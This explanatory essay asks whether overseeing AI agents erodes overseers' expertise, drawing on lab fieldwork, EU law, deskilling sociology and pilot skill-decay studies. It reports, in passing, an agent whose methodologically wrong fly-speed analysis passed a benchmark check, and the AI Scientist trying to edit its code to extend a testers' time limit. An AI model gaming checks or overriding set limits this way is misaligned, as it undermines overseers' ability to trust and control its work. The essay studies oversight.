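# Does supervising AI agents erode the expertise needed to oversee them?

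## What must a person know to oversee an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company database, to carry out a multi-step task with little or no human direction between steps. Its overseer is the person who directs it, checks its work, stops or corrects it, and answers for the result. Often the overseer used to do the same task by hand. It is an open question whether such people keep enough knowledge of the task to judge the agent's work. Sociologists of work and psychologists who study automation were debating older forms of this question long before AI agents existed.

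A case from a fruit-fly lab shows what checking an agent's work can involve. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology team that gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary lab work and then examines how they did it. In one task, a small LED switched on and off while flies moved about, and tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every video frame. The agent had to compare speeds with the light on and with the light off. The lab's norm is to compute the two averages for each fly first, then average across the flies. The agent's numbers were within the benchmark's tolerance, and the researchers at first took the run for a success. When they went through the record of the run, it turned out to be "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had skipped the per-fly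 step and used the data of one heavily labelled fly for the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the group's average speed.

Catching this error required domain competence, which is working knowledge of the field in which the agent acts, as distinct from knowledge of the AI tool. The reader of the record had to know that flies differ from one another, and that an analysis that discards those differences no longer measures what the biologists wanted to measure. The overseers also had unusually favorable conditions, because the team was testing agents and so had a reference answer and was looking for faults. Someone with a queue of other files to approve would quite likely have passed this one.

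Overseeing an AI agent is a form of what automation researchers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and intervenes, instead of operating it by hand. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a machinist who once worked a mill manually and now watches it run a computer program. Its study of more than twenty companies found workers moving into such supervisory roles as generative AI arrived. The mill follows a program that somebody wrote, whereas an agent's user supplies a goal and leaves the procedure open. Passi and Singh say this delegates discretion as well as action, and that failures occur in the gap between goal, plan and execution. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI released in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past the time limit the testers had set, the system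 tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have looked for a way to shorten the run.

### The parts of oversight

Overseeing an agent means specifying the task, monitoring the work, noticing a fault, diagnosing it and intervening. These steps require different kinds of knowledge, as another task from the same laboratory illustrates. The agent had to label moments in a fly's walk as stance, with the leg on the ground, or swing, with the leg in the air. It was given a table of coordinates for each leg tip in each video frame. It had to calculate speeds from the positions, smooth them, and label the leg as in stance when its speed was below 20 millimetres per second.

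To specify this task properly, a person has to know when the labels are meaningful. Flies also move their legs when grooming, so the analysis must cover only the periods when the fly is walking. Someone who does not know this will leave the restriction out, and the agent may then label the grooming periods too, with nothing in the output to suggest a problem. Experienced people are probably prone to leaving out such restrictions as well, because they never need to state them among colleagues. The overseer also needs to know the tool well enough to specify its settings, such as which folders the agent may open and which actions need approval.

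Monitoring largely means choosing what to look at. Ryo, the lab's lead researcher on the project, looked at a plot with one line for a fly's left front leg and one for its right. A walking fly alternates these legs, so the lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. Picking that plot out of everything an agent produces takes some knowledge of flies, and a person can hardly read everything. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

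To notice a fault, a person must know what the work should look like. Someone who knows how flies walk will see immediately that an earlier step went wrong if the two leg traces rise together. But some faults produce results that look as expected. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. An agent that passes data between the two without correcting for this shifts every label by one frame, yet the code runs without errors, the traces still alternate, and the plot looks plausible.

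To trace the shifted labels to their cause, the overseer has to know how the two programming languages number data and at what point the data passed from one to the other, which knowledge of biology doesn't provide. Domain competence therefore has to include practical knowledge of a field, such as its file formats and common mistakes, as well as its theory. The overseer needs to find the cause because the repair depends on it. Labels that flicker between stance and swing may come from a signal that the agent didn't smooth, while labels slightly offset from the movement may come from the numbering.

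To intervene, a person must know the consequences, including which files the agent has already changed, whether anyone can restore them, and how much of the finished work is still usable. Besides this knowledge, the person needs time and the authority to halt the work. Meaningful oversight here means oversight by someone who can notice a fault, understand it, and change the outcome. A person who can do only two of these provides little oversight.

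Passi and Singh instead identify four components that oversight needs: adequate knowledge of the system's capabilities and limits, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the agent systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did.

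In this framework, "knowledge" mostly means knowledge of the agent's outputs, limits, controls and typical failures. Domain competence is not a separate component, although it exposed the substituted fly. Passi and Singh mention it explicitly when they urge deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, to assign oversight only along with the time, training, authority and domain expertise it needs. This seems to give domain competence too little weight, because a user could understand the agent thoroughly, see its whole record, hold every permission and still approve one fly as a stand-in for the group. The fieldwork establishes that faults of this kind occur and shows what it took to find them. It does not measure how often overseers catch them, and a laboratory that exists to test agents would be a poor place to do so.

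### Deskilling, skill loss and skill formation

People use "deskilling" for several changes that need not happen together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), for instance, uses it to mean "skill atrophy", which happens to a person. In the sociology of work, deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job demands, and upskilling is a rise. Skill loss is a fall in what a person can do unaided, usually from lack of practice. Skill formation is a newcomer learning a skill for the first time, and it can fail even when nobody loses a skill they already have.

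To distinguish deskilling, skill loss and failed skill formation, suppose an accounting firm has an agent do its monthly reconciliations, which match clients' books against their bank statements. The accountant's job has been deskilled if it now consists of pressing "approve" and the firm could fill it with someone who has never kept books. An accountant who reconciled accounts by hand for fifteen years, but can no longer do so without help after three years of approving the agent's work, has suffered skill loss. For a graduate who joined after the agent arrived and has never reconciled accounts, the problem is failed skill formation, because there was no skill to lose.

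The distinction between the skill a job requires and the skill a worker has matters because the two can change separately. A job can come to require less skill while the people in it keep theirs, at least for a while, which leaves them overqualified. It is more worrying for oversight when a job requires more skill while the people in it lose theirs. Suppose the agent handles the routine accounts and sends the accountant only the strange ones. The job now demands more skill than before, so a sociologist would classify it as upskilled, but the accountant gets less of the routine practice that may have maintained the skill. One study of that firm could correctly find upskilling while another correctly found skill loss.

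Deskilling, skill loss and skill formation also require different evidence. Researchers can show deskilling without testing anyone, by comparing the content of jobs before and after a technology arrives. To show skill loss, they must test the same people unaided at two points in time, or compare people who kept practising with similar people who stopped. For skill formation, the natural comparison is between newcomers who learned with the technology and those who learned without it. A single unaided test cannot show whether someone who does poorly forgot the skill or never had it.

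### The chain from delegation to harm

The worry about overseers is really a chain of claims. Agents take over the work, so overseers practise it less. With less practice, their competence falls. Less competent overseers catch fewer faults, and the faults that slip through do harm. Mitchell and colleagues compress much of this into the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". (Passi is an author of both that paper and the Data & Society report, so the two do not count as independent voices.)

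Any of these links could fail while the others hold. Overseers may keep practising because the agent does only part of the task or because their employer requires it. Some skills may fade slowly, or hardly at all. The link between competence and faults caught is also doubtful. Checking a piece of work may take less skill than producing it, so an overseer could lose some skill and still check it well. A fully competent overseer may also miss a fault because the record runs to thousands of words or because the agent has already asked for approval twenty times that morning. More practice at the underlying work would not fix those problems.

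The final link depends on the agent as much as on the person. To a first approximation,

expected harm per task = *f* × *m* × *c*

where *f* is the chance that the agent's work contains a fault, *m* is the chance that the overseer misses a fault that is there, and *c* is the average cost of a missed fault. Take some made-up numbers. An agent that errs in 10% of tasks, under an overseer who misses 20% of its faults, lets through 20 faults per thousand tasks. If a better agent errs in only 2% of tasks and the overseer, now badly out of practice, misses 80% of the faults, 16 get through. Competence has collapsed and the harm has gone down slightly.

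This objection to the chain is serious but not decisive, because the three quantities may not move independently. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users grow complacent, which would raise *m* as *f* falls. The cost may also rise if people give better agents more important tasks. The faults that remain in a good agent's work may disproportionately be one-frame faults, which take the most competence to find.

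### What EU law requires of overseers

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bear on what an overseer must know. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote one of them and postponed the other two. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

Article 14 concerns the design of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and certain products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Under the amended Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must reach its deployer in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion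 even when available evidence contradicts it. These requirements apply to what the system makes possible, so a fully compliant system could still be overseen by someone who knows nothing about the work.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). This comes closest to a legal requirement of domain competence. However, the Act defines AI literacy but not competence, so Article 26(2) does not settle whether the overseer must be competent in the work, the AI system or both. Read literally, the paragraph disqualifies an overseer whose competence has lapsed, but it does not require anyone to test for that.

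Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems generally and not only to high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) compares this with the amended text, which requires them to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU's reasons were that a strict duty burdened companies, especially smaller ones, and did not suit so many kinds of organisation. Both versions concern knowledge of AI. The Act defines AI literacy as what people need in order to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A course could therefore satisfy Article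 4 without teaching the subject the AI is working on, such as accounting.

As of December 2026, Article 4 is the only one of the three that applies. The amendments kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but delayed their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. One reason was that harmonised standards, the official technical specifications that let a company show compliance, were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that reconciles accounts or writes ordinary business software would usually fall under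 neither annex, so Article 26 would not require its overseer to have any particular competence, even after the article takes effect.

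## Does automation take skill out of jobs or add it?

Where the law does not say how competent an overseer must be, the employer decides. Sociologists have argued since the 1950s about how employers use that freedom when they bring in new machinery. Some hold that automation removes skill from jobs and moves control to management, others that it removes drudgery and leaves people with more responsible work. They argued mostly about factories and offices, but the dispute centred on the job of watching an automatic process and stepping in when it goes wrong, which is close to what an overseer of AI agents does.

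### Braverman's case for deskilling

*Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) is the best-known statement of the deskilling argument. It begins with a point about wages that the mathematician Charles Babbage made in 1832. A manufacturer who divides a process into separate tasks can buy exactly the skill each task needs. Someone who does the whole job must be able to do its hardest part, and so earns that part's rate even while doing the easiest.

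One of Braverman's examples is an early meatpacking line, which divided its workers into more than thirty specialties at twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The 50-cent men only made the most delicate cuts in the hide or split the backbone. Suppose, with invented hours, that a batch of carcasses takes ten hours of labour, two requiring a 50-cent man and eight requiring only an 18-cent man. All-round butchers at 50 cents would cost $5.00, while the divided team would cost $2.44 even if nobody worked faster.

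One worker can divide a job into steps and still do all of them. Braverman gives the example of a tinsmith with an order for many funnels, who makes a pattern, marks out all the pieces, cuts them all and then rolls them all, because that is quicker than finishing the funnels one by one. He is still a tinsmith because he does every step himself. The craft disappears when an employer permanently gives the cutting to one person and the rolling to another, and Babbage's principle gives the employer a reason to do this.

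Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", complained that workers knew far more about the work than their foremen did, and so could set their own pace. He counted twelve variables in running a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine. From 1880 he spent twenty-six years on experiments to find the best combinations, recording at least 30,000 tests and cutting up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a slide rule, and his machinists had to follow the instructions it produced, whatever their own experience suggested.

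Braverman drew three principles from this. First, management gathers the workers' knowledge and reduces it to rules. Second, it moves the planning into a separate department. Third, it uses its monopoly of the knowledge to prescribe each task in advance, including the method and the time allowed. He called the central move the separation of conception from execution, meaning that some people decide what to do and how, and others carry it out. Management gets cheaper labour, since Taylor expected nearly all the machines to eventually be run by operators "of smaller calibre and attainments". It also gets control, because workers who do not know how long a job should take cannot dispute the pace.

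Braverman saw later machinery, including machine tools that follow a numerical program, as building the same separation into equipment. But he blamed capitalist employers rather than the machinery. A small group of workers with engineering knowledge could run an automatic factory and share the routine jobs among themselves, he wrote, if employers did not stand in the way. His theory is therefore about what competition and the wish for control lead employers to do, and it fails wherever employers have stronger reasons to do something else.

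### Blauner and Bright on the automated plant

Ten years earlier, Robert Blauner reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964). He compared printing, textiles, car assembly and chemicals, using case studies and a 1947 survey of factory workers. He argued that alienation was low in the crafts, highest on the assembly line, and fell again as industries automated. According to *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, a history of this research, Blauner thought full automation could restore control, purposiveness, belonging and selfhood. His model was the chemical plant, where the product moves through closed vessels and pipes while operators read instruments and correct deviations. In Knight's summary of the thesis, automation would turn the worker from a manual operator into a technical supervisor.

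*The Relationship of Technology to Workers' Alienation*, based on a survey of 1,455 employed Americans in 1972 and 1973, later found qualified support for Blauner's predictions. But workers can feel less alienated without knowing more, and Blauner's measure of alienation was itself narrow. Hausknecht, in *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review in *Dissent*, objected that Blauner treated control over the immediate work situation as the only interest that mattered to manual workers. An operator with a calm job and no foreman watching him could do well by that standard without understanding the process.

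Braverman used Blauner's own evidence to support this point. Blauner had conceded that chemical operators did not need to know any chemistry, and had quoted a personnel executive who called them "only watchmen". Braverman added that in June 1971 the best-paid class of chemical operators earned less on average than the worst-paid class of maintenance mechanics, and that a coal-tar works in Lyon had cut the training of a good distiller from six months to three weeks. The industrial sociologist Joan Woodward attributed the operators' lower pay to job classifications written for manual trades, which left out their perceptual and conceptual skill. Braverman found this implausible because employers everywhere else pay more for conceptual skill than for manual skill.

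Pay is weak evidence of whether automation adds or removes skill, because it also reflects bargaining power and how many people want the job. Training time is better evidence, though it probably measures what an operator needs on an ordinary day. Three weeks of training may be enough to run a still when the readings are normal but far too little to work out what a strange reading means.

James Bright, of Harvard Business School, had looked at skill directly. For *Automation and Management* (1958), he studied thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the time, including an engine plant, a bakery, an oil refinery and a coal mine, and rated their operations on a seventeen-level scale of mechanisation. Braverman reports Bright's conclusions as follows.

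| Level of mechanisation | Who or what controls the machine | Skill the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker, with hand tools and then power tools | Rises |
| 5–8 | A mechanical control that still depends on the worker | Falls overall, though some skills rise |
| 9–11 | An external control, with the machine signalling its own needs | Mostly falls |
| 12–17 | The machine, which adjusts its own action | Falls to little or nothing |

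A metalworker using a file needs dexterity. A metalworker who guides a power tool by hand must also know how to set and direct it, and becomes a machinist. Once the machine guides its own tool, someone with much less training can load it, start it and inspect the parts. At the highest levels of automation, the operator is, in Bright's words, "a sort of watchman, a monitor, a helper". Bright wrote that the lack of upgrading in skills startled him. Upgrading was scarce even among the people who repaired the equipment. One plant had a maintenance crew of 700, including 80 electricians, but its engineer needed only three or four people per shift who could repair electronics.

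Bright offered his curve as a "suggested average experience", so it is a judgement, not a measurement. It also describes machines that are running normally. Bright defined a truly automatic machine as one that needs no human help to function normally, so its operator contributes little almost by definition. AI agents adjust their own actions, as the machines at the top of his scale do, but less reliably. The agent in the fruit-fly laboratory finished its task unaided, but it had let one fly stand for the group, and a watchman would not have caught that. Whether overseers end up on the falling side of Bright's curve depends on how often agents go wrong in ways that only a knowledgeable person can see.

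### Two meanings of skill, and two ways for it to change

Part of this disagreement comes from studies measuring different things. *Deciphering Prometheus* (Spenner, 1983) found that studies of the whole workforce suggested little net change in skill, while case studies of particular industries found large increases and decreases.

Spenner defines skill as substantive complexity, or how demanding the tasks are, and autonomy, or how much freedom the worker has to decide what to do and how. Fraser, in *Deskilling*, describes the two as only loosely related. The accountant left with only the strange cases has a more complex job than before, but less autonomy if the software also sets the order of the cases and the time allowed for each. Blauner could cite the added complexity as support for his view, and Braverman could cite the lost autonomy for his. But Braverman's theory requires complexity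 and autonomy to fall together, and Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, observe that he asserts this link without testing it.

Spenner also separated change in the content of jobs from change in the mix of jobs. The average skill that work demands is

*S* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

where *p* is the share of workers in each job and *s* is the skill that the job requires. Take an invented factory with 80 machinists, whose job rates 6 out of 10 for skill, and 20 engineers, whose job rates 9. The average is 6.6. New machines then reduce the machinist's job to a 5, and the factory changes its workforce to 50 machinists and 50 engineers. The average is now 7.0. The change in content took 0.8 off the average, and the change in mix added 1.2.

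In this factory, the machinists' jobs require less skill while the average skill across the whole payroll rises, so it is accurate to report either deskilling or upskilling. But the higher average does little for oversight if the machinists are the ones who check the parts.

Large surveys have mostly found modest skill upgrading, but Adler and Borys could find only one study in a review by Spenner that had measured the technology at all. That study, a 1969 survey of 2,662 American jobs by Eva Mueller and colleagues, found that skill and influence rose among the 228 workers who had held the same job for five years and had received a new machine. But employers may be more likely to replace the worker when a machine makes the job easier, and this group would then leave out the deskilled jobs.

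Adler and Borys linked 1980 census data on 20.3 million manufacturing workers to government ratings of what each occupation demands, then compared industries with more and less equipment per worker. The heavily mechanised industries required more of some kinds of skill and less of others. Adler and Borys weighted each kind by its effect on wages, after allowing for other influences on pay, and found that overall skill requirements were slightly higher in the more mechanised industries. Because the data come from a single year, they do not show how any job changed when machines were introduced. Weighting by wages also means that badly paid skills hardly count, even if an overseer would need them. The ratings can also miss a skill altogether. The National Academies' *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) noted that job analysts had given little attention to emotional labour, such as keeping a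 customer calm.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication. The paper estimated that this explained 60% of the growth in relative demand for American college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations. So the mix of jobs was changing, but jobs themselves were also coming to require more skill, the opposite of what Braverman expected. The argument is less reassuring about AI agents, because they take on many tasks for which nobody has written down the rules.

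The evidence on autonomy is less settled. *Placing job characteristics in context*, a meta-analysis of how workers describe their jobs, found that workers have reported more varied skills and more autonomy since 1975. Britain's national skills surveys found that jobs came to require more qualifications and training between 1986 and 2006, but that employees' discretion over their own tasks fell during the 1990s. If the British figures are right, jobs across a whole economy can become more complex while workers lose autonomy. For an overseer, that would mean harder cases with less say over how to handle them.

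Paul Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) brought together such objections to Braverman. Case studies of crafts that employers had broken up cannot establish a trend for the whole workforce, because new skilled work appears elsewhere. Employers also have aims besides cheaper labour. A firm can save on wages by hiring people who cannot recognise a fault, but if faults are expensive, they may outweigh the saving.

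### How employers keep control

Braverman tended to assume that managers gain control by taking knowledge away from workers. Brecher, a labour historian, objected in 1977 that workers' own actions influence how managers design jobs, so the issue is power as much as degraded work. Other writers of the late 1970s showed that managers had several ways to keep control, some of which left workers' skills intact.

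Andrew Friedman's *Industry and Labour* (1977) contrasted direct control, which is close to Taylor's system, with responsible autonomy. Managers usually grant responsible autonomy to workers who would be hard to replace, giving them status and discretion in the hope that they will use it in the firm's interest. Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), distinguished simple control by a boss who watches the workers, technical control by machinery that sets the pace, and bureaucratic control by written procedures and promotion ladders. Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant to find out why people there worked as hard as they did. He concluded in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) that the workers had made a game of beating the piece-rate quota, and that by playing it they came to accept its rules.

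An overseer of agents could work under any of these regimes. A senior lawyer who decides which of an agent's drafts to read closely has responsible autonomy. A claims reviewer whose screen brings up the next file as soon as the last one closes is under technical control, but may know just as much about the work as the lawyer. Burawoy's game is the most worrying for oversight, because if the firm counts files closed per hour, the overseer wins by approving them.

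### Does conception survive without execution?

Under Taylor's scientific management, machinists still carried out the work but no longer planned it. Someone overseeing an AI agent seems to be in the opposite position, deciding what the agent should do and leaving it to do the work. On this view, agents give workers back the planning that scientific management took away. This fits Shoshana Zuboff's later argument, based on automated mills, that new technology reduces craft skill but demands more conceptual skill.

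However, the overseer keeps less than this suggests, because conception in Braverman's sense includes deciding how to do a thing as well as what to do, and an agent makes many of the decisions about how. In the fruit-fly laboratory, the agent decided how to average the speeds, and the error was in that decision. Braverman expected something like this within office work. He wrote that once employers have separated mental labour from manual labour, they subdivide the mental labour by the same rule. He also thought that the lower ranks of supervisors often worked almost as blindly as the people under them.

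More than a century ago, Taylor also noticed skill loss among people who direct work they no longer do. The foremen and superintendents he described had been first-class workers in their trades, but employers who judged a day's work from their own experience were relying on experience that had "frequently grown hazy with age". He made this remark in passing and did not measure the loss.

Taylor's planners could direct machining without doing any because his experiments had given them knowledge they no longer got from practice. Building this substitute for the machinists' experience took him twenty-six years and 800,000 pounds of metal. The planners also found out about their mistakes, since a badly chosen speed would soon wear out the tool or spoil the part. People can apparently keep the ability to plan work they don't do if they have another source of knowledge and correction. For an overseer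 of agents, that might be a set of tasks with known answers, like the fly laboratory's, or a record of which approved work later turned out to be wrong. An overseer who has only the agent's output, and seldom learns which approvals were mistakes, has no comparable substitute for practice.

### What employers have done with generative AI

Armstrong and Shah found workers moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them, but they found no consistent effect on skill requirements. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conducted dozens of interviews between 2023 and 2025, mostly at large, long-established firms in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing.

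Whether an AI tool lowered the skill a job required depended largely on the problem the company wanted to solve. Some tools lower the skill a person needs to get started in an unfamiliar field. A mechanical engineer at one manufacturer used an AI coding tool to program a prototype's electronics after failing to learn the language from web forums. Other tools take over near-routine work or assemble material that used to come from many experts, and their users have to know enough to judge the result. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used one to draft parts of its applications for the approval of new medicines. Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice could do this job with help from trusted colleagues but not with the AI tool, because a novice could not tell whether the tool's draft was right.

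The drafting tool also looks much like Taylor's first principle. Staff used to assemble an application by tracking down experts and asking them. The tool predicts what the experts would say from what they have already written, so the company now holds, in usable form, knowledge it once had to ask people for. The stated aim was speed, and Armstrong and Shah do not describe the change as a transfer of control. Still, experts have less bargaining power when nobody needs to consult them. Colleagues may also learn less from one another, and one financial firm worried that its teams collaborated less as they used generative AI more.

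Elsewhere employees gained real discretion. An insurer that the study calls Lambda opened an AI platform to thousands of staff after a ten-minute tutorial and let them find their own uses for it, which is close to Friedman's responsible autonomy. But when staff proposed more than 300 uses for official adoption in 2023, the company selected about 30, so management kept the decisions most likely to change people's jobs. Over the period the companies also built fewer tools themselves and bought more from outside, so vendors now make some of the choices about what a reviewer sees and can change.

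Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers, and even the designers of the tools, have substantial discretion over how skill demands change. This counts against the strongest reading of Braverman, in which competition pushes every firm the same way. It doesn't refute him, because three years is a short time for competition to take effect, and most of the people interviewed were managers, who may describe their own choices favorably. The companies began to discuss agents only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah predict, but did not observe, that supervising agents will be more demanding than supervising earlier office automation, because the earlier software repeated a fixed series of steps.

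Supervisory jobs already differ widely in quality. People generally consider operating complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace to be interesting and well paid, if intense. Machine operators who oversee automated equipment in factories often earn less, and their jobs are harder to fill. Armstrong and Shah see the same range emerging with generative AI, as some people interpret and troubleshoot its output while others do tedious content review.

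Under Babbage's principle, a firm might end up with both by hiring low-paid reviewers for most of an agent's output and keeping a few experts for the cases the reviewers refer to them. This would save money the same way the meatpacking line did, but it works only if the reviewers know the work well enough to tell which files need an expert. Without that knowledge, a reviewer hired at the 18-cent rate would have had no reason to refer the one-fly average to an expert.

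## How does skill fade when people monitor work instead of doing it?

An experienced practitioner put in charge of an AI agent can tell good work from bad at first, but from then on mostly watches. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave several reasons why people in a similar position, the operators of automated industrial plants, might lose their skills. Engineers who thought operators were unreliable automated everything they could, which left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. Taking over requires skills that automation stops operators from practising.

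A practised operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. When the output swings, this operator also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was clumsy. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would during normal running.

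Knowledge of the process fades as well. People most easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge thought that operators build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a worry that the first people to monitor automated plants were "riding on their skills" from having run them by hand, skills that later operators could not be expected to have. If the people overseeing AI agents learned the work by doing it themselves, their early success probably overstates how well the same arrangement will work once they retire.

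Bainbridge also doubted that operators could do the monitoring. If a computer weighs more factors than an operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check each decision, only judge whether the results look acceptable. Some operators evidently disliked the arrangement. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

### Forgetting without practice

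Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, so estimates of the effect's size have to come from other research. Arthur and colleagues published an influential meta-analysis of skill decay in 1998, but the studies available to early reviewers mostly tested people after gaps of days or weeks. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) set out to replicate the 1998 meta-analysis with newer studies, many of which followed people for months or years.

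The journal article *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month a skill went unused. Over a year, that is nearly one standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average performer to the bottom sixth of the group as it was after training. People lost half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gain in speed after about thirteen. If the same holds for checking work, an overseer who is out of practice may become unreliable while still working quickly.

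These figures describe skills with a physical component, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. Tatel excluded tests in which people only recited a procedure or recognised the right answer, although those tasks are closer to what an overseer of agents does. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covers knowledge as well as skill. Across 111 results from 35 manuscripts, it reports a moderate average decline (effect size −0.38), with no clear linear relationship between the decline and the length of the gap. We therefore can't use these numbers to predict when an accountant's judgement will fade.

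A more basic difficulty in applying these studies to overseers is that the participants had largely stopped using the skill. An overseer sees the work every day, and watching might be a form of practice.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots are a good test case because they spend much of each flight supervising automatic systems, which researchers can switch off in a simulator. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots who had just passed a routine licence check. Each flew an approach with one engine dead and without the autopilot, the automatic throttle or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. The pilots then had to climb away when cloud hid the runway.

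An examiner judged that 78% of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted and that 22% were weaker but tolerable. Total career hours did not predict any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier airspeed (*r* = −0.44, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between pilots). Ebbatson tested dozens of such correlations, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance. Pilots also have some choice about when to fly by hand, and those who do it well may choose it more often.

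Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots whom an airline had picked at random, so the sample did not depend on volunteers. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal approach path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flight hours or years since flight school. According to Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, the short-haul pilots had made 16 or 17 landings in the past month and the long-haul pilots only two or three. Long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours, against 3,400 for short-haul first officers, but that experience did not make up for their lack of recent practice.

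The two groups flew different aircraft, which could explain part of the difference, although Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. The difference was big enough to matter in practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found in an earlier experiment that 7 of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for a licence test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers.

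In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots and found their hand-flying mostly intact, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Their results may differ from Haslbeck and Hoermann's because they counted only errors that mattered operationally, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots drifted from an ideal line. With 16 pilots, they would also have detected only a large difference. Taken together, these experiments most likely mean that hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but stays safe for most pilots.

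The thinking that goes with hand-flying held up much less well. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. All but one of the 16 pilots could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but didn't keep checking where they were and what came next.

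The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
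| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but far fewer kept the fault from affecting the flight. All five who didn't cross-check the lagging altimeter strayed from their altitude. Noticing a fault held up best among the abilities that meaningful oversight requires. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

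The experiment found a weakness in these 16 pilots, but nobody had tested them before automation took over their navigation. The conclusion that they lost skill is therefore an inference from their reports of thorough early training, though an older study supports it. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their well-learned hand-eye skills held up, but skills such as recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. Overseeing AI agents rarely requires hand-eye skills, so the skills that deteriorated are more relevant to it.

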